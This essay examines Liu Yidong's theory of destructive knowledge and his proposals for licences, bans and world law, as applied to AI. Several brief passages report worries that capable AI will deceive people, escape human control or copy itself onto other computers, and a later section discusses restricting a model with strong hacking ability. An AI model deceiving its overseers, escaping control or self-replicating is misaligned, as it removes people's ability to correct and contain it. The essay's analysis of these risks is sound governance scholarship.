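AI researchers face a similar difficulty, which they call scalable oversight, in working out how people can supervise a system more capable than they are. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning Chinese computer scientist, warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. Liu's claim about concealment concerned people, and in 2020 he did not extend it to machines, but it may be the part of his theory most useful for thinking about AI.

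### What Liu says about AI

AI is a minor subject in the 2020 article. Liu names it, along with synthetic biology and gene editing, as a fast-moving field that has caused alarm and a rush of interest in ethics. He also lists it among the weapons that he thinks deterrence cannot contain. He includes "strong AI", meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, on a short list of research that he thinks should require a licence. He also wants AI systems to help find and delete unlicensed results online.

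Two remarks about robots are more unusual. Liu writes that the world will always contain bad people, extremists "and robots" who would use destructive technology to give orders and do evil. He later says that advanced technology allows unimportant people and robots to make enormous mistakes. He calls this the "magic ring dilemma", after the ring whose power nobody can resist. He does not explain in either place how a robot would come to do such things.

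By 2024 AI had become his leading evidence. In the abstract of "Bottom-line Thinking and the Reconsideration of Science and Technology", he writes that the explosion of AI and the feeble response to it reveal the flaws of the Western model of science, the fragility of society and the weakness of academic research. The English abstract has "mainstream" where the Chinese has "Western". The English wording is easier to defend, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are also competing to develop AI.

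The keywords of the 2024 article include the "bullet-train dilemma" (动车困境). Liu had explained in 2020 that people usually discover a mistake while the activity is under way, and that instead of stopping to correct it, they carry on, argue and make repairs at the same time. AI is a good example. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading developer paused. The Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks, called the idea of stopping AI development naive.

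Legislation on AI came fairly quickly, but it is feeble by Liu's standard, which is whether safeguards prevent the worst outcome. China introduced rules for generative AI in August 2023, and the European Union's AI Act came into force a year later, but neither law stops a company from building a more capable system.

### Destructive knowledge, or something else?

Liu's remarks leave room for three different claims about AI, and his concept does not suit them equally well.

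One possibility is that AI know-how is itself destructive knowledge. Liu implied this in 2020 when he grouped strong AI with gene editing in his proposal for licences, since gene editing is on his list of destructive knowledge. But he did not add AI to that list, which contains only nuclear and genetic examples. If he had, he would have needed to say which part of AI is the "core". The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from research on translation and is now used in many kinds of products.

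Much of what makes a model dangerous is also in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People can't read and remember these numbers the way a physicist learns a principle. A company can delete them, which nobody can do with the idea of fission, although the methods for training another model remain. So it would be more natural to classify a trained model as a product of destructive knowledge than as the knowledge itself.

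Another claim is that AI helps people find and use other destructive knowledge. Liu holds this view too, if Wang Yanyu is right in reporting that he thinks AI can produce such knowledge. The claim also follows easily from his theory. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described how they had reversed a drug-design program so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and turning a candidate into a weapon would still take much more work.

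AI could also weaken the protection that comes from would-be attackers lacking skills. The Aum Shinrikyo sect sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax, and a competent adviser might have noticed the error, though the sect would still have had to grow and spread the right one. In a joint statement, the scientists who met in London in April 2026 asked governments to work together against both AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of techniques for biological misuse, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Liu's theory needs hardly any change to cover this danger, because people still do the harm and AI lets more of them do it.

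Only the remaining claim, that AI will escape human control, fits badly with Liu's concept of destructive knowledge. He seems to believe the claim, since he calls artificial general intelligence a new species. But the words "military or malicious" in his definition, read strictly, exclude a system that escapes its makers.

He could drop those words. Knowledge of how to build an uncontrollable system would then count as destructive whatever its makers intended, and the lesson he draws from Hahn would still apply, because a careful and well-meaning laboratory could cause the disaster. Much of the rest of his argument would not, because his reasons for expecting catastrophe are mostly about human greed, rivalry and temptation, while losing control of a machine is partly an engineering problem. If engineers learned how to keep such systems under control, the same research that created the danger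 would have reduced it, a possibility his theory barely allows for.

Other Chinese scientists state the fear of losing control more directly. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi, of the Institute of Automation in Liu's academy, told the United Nations Security Council that AI may replace humanity and cause its extinction, in both the short and the long term. Wang treats strong AI as the major AI risk of the future and proposes a specialised field to study such risks. Wang expects present governance to fail for reasons close to Liu's: ethical principles are not binding, companies do not regulate themselves, terrorists can use the technology, and no area of innovation is off limits.

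### Claude Mythos and selective release

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. That June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

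This looks like a counterexample to Liu's claim that societies cannot innovate selectively. A company kept a dangerous product from the public and let defenders use it first. The later safeguards were also selective, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can examine each request and decline to answer it, which the publisher of a textbook on fission cannot do.

Liu's claim, however, is about which knowledge people produce, and Anthropic restricted the model only after building it. The restriction on that class of model also lasted only about two months before the public version appeared. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that kept to the trend would have matched it around November. One company's restriction can therefore give defenders a head start of months, which is useful only if they repair their software in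 that time.

The safeguards also depend on the company keeping control of the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without any filter, and anyone could do the same with a comparable model if another developer published one. Liu's argument about 233 jurisdictions applies here in a milder form, since few companies can build such a model but one careless company is enough. The case therefore counts against his strongest statement, that people cannot separate the uses of a technology, but leaves his doubts about lasting control mostly intact. It also concerns people misusing AI, so it is not evidence about whether a model would escape control.

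### The case for adapting

Li Zhengfeng and his Tsinghua colleague Liu Yaoyao think that governance can change with the technology. In their 2024 paper, *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点* ("Governance of Science and Technology Ethics Must Grasp the New Features of the New Technological Revolution"), they agree with Liu Yidong on much of the diagnosis. They write that ethical problems now arise as early as basic research and often fall outside existing ethical frameworks. Neural networks are so opaque and unpredictable that traditional tests, which assume a system behaves in a fixed way, may no longer work.

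They propose combining "agile" governance, which means revising rules as risks change, with preventive governance, which means trying to foresee those risks. They also want review committees that mix scientists with humanities scholars, more research on ethics, and ethical education for students and the public. Xu Xu and colleagues likewise call for adjusted ethical standards, and say designers should have enough time to test a technology before its users bear the consequences.

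Liang Zheng, also of Tsinghua, gave the historical case for optimism to *Wenhui Bao*. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale, and people were still adding protections such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. But Liang conceded that AI was moving uncomfortably fast. Another weakness of the comparison is that engineers learned about car safety from many crashes, each small enough for society to survive.

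The Tsinghua approach is more practical than Liu Yidong's for ordinary harms, such as biased algorithms or the loss of privacy, because these problems differ from place to place and regulators can learn from their mistakes. But for ruinous harms it has a flaw that Liu Yidong would quickly notice, because nothing in it compels an unwilling laboratory to take part. Li and Liu Yaoyao also say that accurate, uniform ethical principles are hard to achieve, yet they ask review committees to draw up principles that are valid worldwide.

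Official discussion in China has meanwhile grown more concerned about catastrophe. In February 2026 a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily published the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the slogan "better slow than sorry". In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

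The shift bears on Liu's account of how societies correct large mistakes, though it is not evidence of his influence, and the essay's main fear is the one his concept describes least well. In 2020 he gave four conditions for correction: people must agree on what is wrong, expect to gain from changing course, act together effectively, and have other favourable circumstances. He said environmental policy had met only the first, citing America's refusal to sign the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States in fact signed but never ratified. He overlooked the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, helped by manufacturers who had substitutes to sell. On technological risk, Liu thought in 2020 that people had not even agreed on what was wrong. The *Qiushi* essay suggests they are now closer to agreement on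 AI, but companies and governments still expect to gain more from advancing than from holding back.

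## Liu's proposals for control at the source of research

Liu's remedy starts with "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a rule for making decisions while experts still disagree. Under this rule, people base decisions on the worst outcome they must prevent, even before anyone knows how likely it is. The phrase is common in Chinese politics, and Xi Jinping used it in January 2019 when he told senior officials to guard against major risks. In a 2020 article, Liu applies the rule to technology, arguing that people should develop a technology only if they can control its harms, however large its benefits.

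### Testing the rule

Liu would slow or suspend high-risk research while the dispute between optimists and pessimists continues. He reasons that humanity loses at most some time if the pessimists are wrong, but that disasters multiply and humanity misses its chance to save itself if the optimists are wrong. He answers the complaint about delay by saying that humanity has a long future and, unlike a company or an individual, can spare a few decades.

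Delaying research for a few decades would also harm sick people. Liu lists recombinant DNA as destructive knowledge. In 1974 American biologists called for a pause in some experiments with it, and in February 1975 they and foreign colleagues met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under containment rules. American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982 and a recombinant hepatitis B vaccine in 1986. Nobody at Asilomar could have shown that the world would control every misuse of the technique, so Liu's rule, read strictly, would have prolonged the pause and delayed both products.

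The delay might still be worth its cost. Suppose that waiting 30 years costs a million lives a year, and that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Waiting then saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points.

The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that a fairly small risk can justify a long delay, even if we give no weight to future generations. It also shows why Liu needs probabilities. If waiting lowered the risk by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average but lead to 30 million deaths.

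The rule also needs a standard for when a harm is under control. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, takes a more engineering-based approach to bottom-line thinking about AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"). Weng treats an AI "Chernobyl accident" as the outcome to avoid and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case analysis and backup systems, all of which a developer could put in place while continuing to work.

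Others object to starting from the worst case at all. *中国人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), an essay in the June 2026 issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that "risk anxiety" leads people to demand early and strict regulation of all AI, ignoring differences in capability, use and stage of development. This is a good objection to strict rules for every chatbot, but it has less force against Liu, who singles out strong AI.

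### Rivals who do not wait

Waiting also does little good if someone else carries on. Liu replies with the competition-mode trap. Every country sees a reason to own nuclear weapons, but humanity as a whole has none, just as no creature would keep inside its body something that could kill it dozens of times over. This explains why everyone would gain if all stopped together, but it gives a government much less reason to stop alone.

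Liu tries to close the gap with a model of when leaders confront problems and when they avoid them. If events move slowly, leaders can leave the consequences to their successors, so avoiding a problem may be shrewd. If events move fast, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, they face the consequences of their own decisions. Technology now moves fast, and the rich can't buy their way out of its worst risks as they can with pollution. Liu concludes that self-interest should make leaders confront the danger.

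The model treats each leader's decision separately, but a president who fears an AI catastrophe within five years may also fear losing the race to a rival within two, and can do more about the race. Fast change makes both fears more pressing.

### Hard ethics

Liu calls existing codes "soft" because researchers can ignore them or move elsewhere. His replacement, "hard ethics" (科技硬伦理), has five elements:

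1. Forbidden research. Some research is off limits, and anyone who breaks the rules loses the right to work in that field, or to publish, for life.
2. Licences. Experts in high-risk fields, such as synthetic biology, gene editing and strong AI, need a licence from a national or international authority, which can revoke it.
3. Tracing codes. High-risk results in any medium carry a code showing that their author has a licence. AI systems help find and delete results whose code is missing or false.
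4. Uniform world law. Countries adopt the same laws and ethical rules through the United Nations and similar bodies.
5. Values within science. Ethical judgement becomes part of research itself.

Liu explains the last element with a geometric picture that goes back to his 2000 paper. He calls present-day science "flat", with one axis for phenomena and another for analysis. He would add a third axis, for value, to make science "three-dimensional", so that controlling the harm would be part of doing the research well. He also wants a cap on total major technological risk, but gives no unit for measuring it.

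China has already tried something like the lifetime ban. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Shenzhen court sent him to prison for three years, and the authorities barred him for life from reproductive medicine and from public research funding. After his release in 2022, he announced a new laboratory in Beijing for gene therapy. Liu's ban would be wider, since it covers the whole field and publication too. But like He's ban, it would come after the offence, so it could prevent a ruinous disaster only by deterring people, and it would hardly deter a terrorist.

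### One laboratory from licence to publication

Liu gives no example, so this hypothetical one is inferred from his five elements. In it, a Singapore company's forty researchers want to train an AI system that can do AI research without human help.

Each researcher would need a licence, because the project is close to strong AI. Liu attaches licences to experts, so it is unclear whether the company, its investors or the engineers who run its computers would need one. The researchers would then check whether the work is forbidden. In 2020 Liu proposed licensing strong AI, but by 2024 he wanted to halt research on artificial general intelligence, so under his later view the project would probably end at this check.

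If the research went ahead, the plan would have to cover possible harms and ways of controlling them. Licence holders would also have to follow a 2007 declaration by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Under the declaration, scientists should examine every possible consequence of their work, change or stop the work if they find a danger, and suspend it and warn the public if they can't decide alone. If a test halfway through training showed that an AI system could copy itself onto other computers, the team would stop and perhaps warn the public, but competitors would also learn from the warning that such a system was possible.

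When publishing research, the company would put tracing codes on its paper, photographs and videos. Websites would check the codes and delete unlicensed copies. But a code shows only that the author has a licence, so a licensed researcher could still publish complete instructions for building a dangerous system. This is a serious flaw by Liu's own standards, because he worries about the knowledge itself, whoever produced it. To fix it, somebody would have to review the contents before publication. The scheme would also have to cover model weights, which may be more dangerous than anything in the paper.

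### The intelligence industry revolution

Liu does not expect hard ethics to work unless society also changes. He calls this wider change the "intelligence industry revolution" (智业革命). 智 means intellect or wisdom, and 业 means a line of business, as in the words for agriculture (农业) and manufacturing (工业). In Chinese business writing, 智业 usually refers to consulting, planning and other work that sells ideas, so "intelligence" here means human intelligence, not AI.

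The subtitle of Liu's 2007 book names three transformations that the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge forces on the world: those of science and technology, industry, and society. Liu Xiaoting describes the strategy as a move from putting construction and sales first to putting safety first.

The 2020 article gives a later version of the programme. In science, Liu wants research that respects the bottom line and a larger role for the social sciences and interdisciplinary work. In industry, he wants growth to come from think tanks, cultural and creative businesses, and social enterprises, which trade for a social purpose. In politics, he would put human security ahead of national security. He also wants society to rehearse possible mistakes in advance instead of learning by making them.

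The emphasis on think tanks and culture fits Liu's claim that governments need technology companies to keep selling upgrades because those companies provide jobs. If more people earned a living from ideas and culture, governments would have less reason to protect dangerous innovation. But cultural industries may be hard to keep separate from dangerous technology. Video games are a cultural industry, and the graphics chips that companies developed for them became the standard hardware for training AI.

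Liu also proposes a "distribution revolution" (分配革命). He argues that markets pay too little to people who serve society's long-term needs, and that nobody would be a billionaire if pay followed contribution. Much higher rewards for protecting human safety would attract talented people, who would then form an interest group able to stand up to the groups that profit from extensive innovation. This is one of his better ideas, because he recognises that good arguments alone seldom defeat organised interests.

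But it is hard to reward somebody for preventing a disaster. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed when the date changed to 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. High rewards could also tempt experts to exaggerate dangers. Liu does not explain who would measure contributions to safety or pay for them.

### Liu Dachun's "reconsideration"

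In his 2024 article on bottom-line thinking, Liu Yidong combines the rule with the more conciliatory philosophy of Liu Dachun of Renmin University in Beijing. In *Reconsideration of Science and Technology*, Liu Dachun (2025) recommends critical reconsideration (审度) in place of both scientism, which defends science, and anti-scientism, which treats it as harmful. This approach draws on Marx and tries to balance the universal with the local, and efficient means with worthwhile ends. In *科技审度与新科技文化* ("Reconsideration and New Culture of Science and Technology"), Liu Dachun (2024) adds that science became distant from the rest of culture when it came to dominate it, and should now rejoin the arts and humanities.

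Liu Yidong praised this approach in 2020 for opening up new questions, and in 2024 he gave it a practical role. He proposed bottom-line thinking for cases where people debate without deciding, and reconsideration for openness, moderation and decisions by consensus. Reconsideration also suits his plan to add values to science.

Bottom-line thinking and reconsideration don't fit together easily, because bottom-line thinking is meant to let people act without consensus. A philosophy of tolerance is also hard to reconcile with lifetime bans. Perhaps Liu Yidong intends bottom-line thinking for the emergency and reconsideration for the slower reform of science. That would be consistent, but someone would still have to decide when the emergency was over.

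### Bans, world law and deletion

Liu himself raises one of the best objections to bans at the source, the forbidden-zone dilemma (科研禁区困境), in which nobody can recognise a dangerous line of research until it is too late to ban it. The dilemma extends an idea of David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who observed that by the time people can foresee a technology's effects, it is hard to change. Liu adds that a forbidden zone is easy to establish only if it is too narrow to stop researchers.

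In response, Liu proposes procedures for making decisions by a deadline and without consensus. These could help a government impose a wide ban over objections, but not recognise an unknown danger. To prevent the discovery of fission, a regulator in 1933 would have had to forbid much of neutron physics without knowing why. *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* offers a milder approach, which treats ethical norms as working assumptions that people keep updating. It still sets boundaries for research but recommends proportionate measures, and a lifetime ban would be hard to justify with a working assumption.

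The dilemma has exceptions. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (December 2024), Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues argued that nobody should create bacteria built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because immune systems might fail to stop them. They thought creating such bacteria would not be possible for at least a decade, and some of them had worked towards it. Early bans are therefore possible when scientists can infer a danger from basic principles, which supports Liu's proposal but weakens his dilemma.

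World law would be hard to establish because it has to bind the same 233 jurisdictions that Liu says ethics cannot bind. The UN General Assembly can't legislate for the world, and treaties bind only the countries that join them. The nearest precedent is Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But each state enforces it at home, and any of the five permanent members could veto a stricter version. Su and Jia reject the nuclear model for AI and call for arrangements that suit the technology and the rivalry between China and the United States.

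Liu defends his strict rules by arguing that the danger is urgent. Urgency is a reason to want a world law, but it doesn't make governments more likely to accept one. An agreement among the few countries able to train the most capable AI models would be easier to reach, though it would not do much to control dangerous research in biology.

Checking a code is simple, but before a computer can delete high-risk results, it must work out which of the world's documents contain them. Suppose it examines ten million documents, of which 100 are unlicensed high-risk results, and correctly classifies 99% of both the high-risk and the harmless documents. It would find 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless documents. Human reviewers could save some of these from deletion, but they would need to understand the science.

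Whoever ran the system could also delete criticism. An unlicensed outsider who discovered that a licensed laboratory was hiding a danger might have no right to publish the evidence, and Liu describes no court or appeal to protect such a person. Deletion may also fail at its main purpose. In 1979 the American government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. If nobody can unlearn knowledge, as Liu himself believes, deletion would probably mostly delay its spread.

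### The West, China and a different kind of AI

Liu blames the Western market economy for sacrificing the environment and safety to growth. He complains that Silicon Valley builds things first and asks forgiveness later, and he ends the 2020 article by saying that China's peaceful rise brings new hope for human security. But in his 2015 essay he acknowledged that both developing and developed countries were putting more and more into high technology. Liu Xiaoting blames centralised political power as well as capital.

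Liu Yidong's other work shows how hard it is to stay out of the race. In *弘扬科学精神、工匠精神，构建愿景驱动的自组织科研* ("Developing Scientific Spirit and Craftsman Spirit"), Liu and Gao Lu (2023) discuss how China can become self-reliant in science sooner. They want to protect academic freedom and let scientists lead, which would be hard to combine with Liu's proposals for forbidden zones and deletion.

Wang Dazhou, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes a similar case for China in *从中国式现代化看科技重大风险全球治理* ("On the Global Governance of Major Scientific and Technological Risks", 2024). He thinks a Chinese culture of harmony can turn enemies into friends, and he expects other countries to accept the idea once China is strong enough to prevail without fighting. But this requires China to get ahead first, and Americans who trust their own country's intentions can argue for an American lead in the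 same way.

Liu's hope seems to depend on what China chooses to do. He warns China not to follow the Western path of innovating first and thinking about ethics later. In *人工智能B模式* ("AI Mode B"), Liu (2024) suggests an alternative to the present approach, Mode A. He says Mode A aims at artificial general intelligence and has raised the probability of doom to between 10% and 50%. Mode B would aim at helping people do more. Liu would find researchers whose original work suits this aim, fund them and put them in charge.

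Mode B gives a country a reason to leave the race without giving up on AI. But the two modes may be hard to keep apart, since a general model that helps a programmer may soon do the programmer's job alone. Liu also presents Mode B as the next "commanding height" in great-power competition, four years after he argued that cooperation matters more than competition. This may be politically shrewd, but it weakens his claim that rivalry is the trap.
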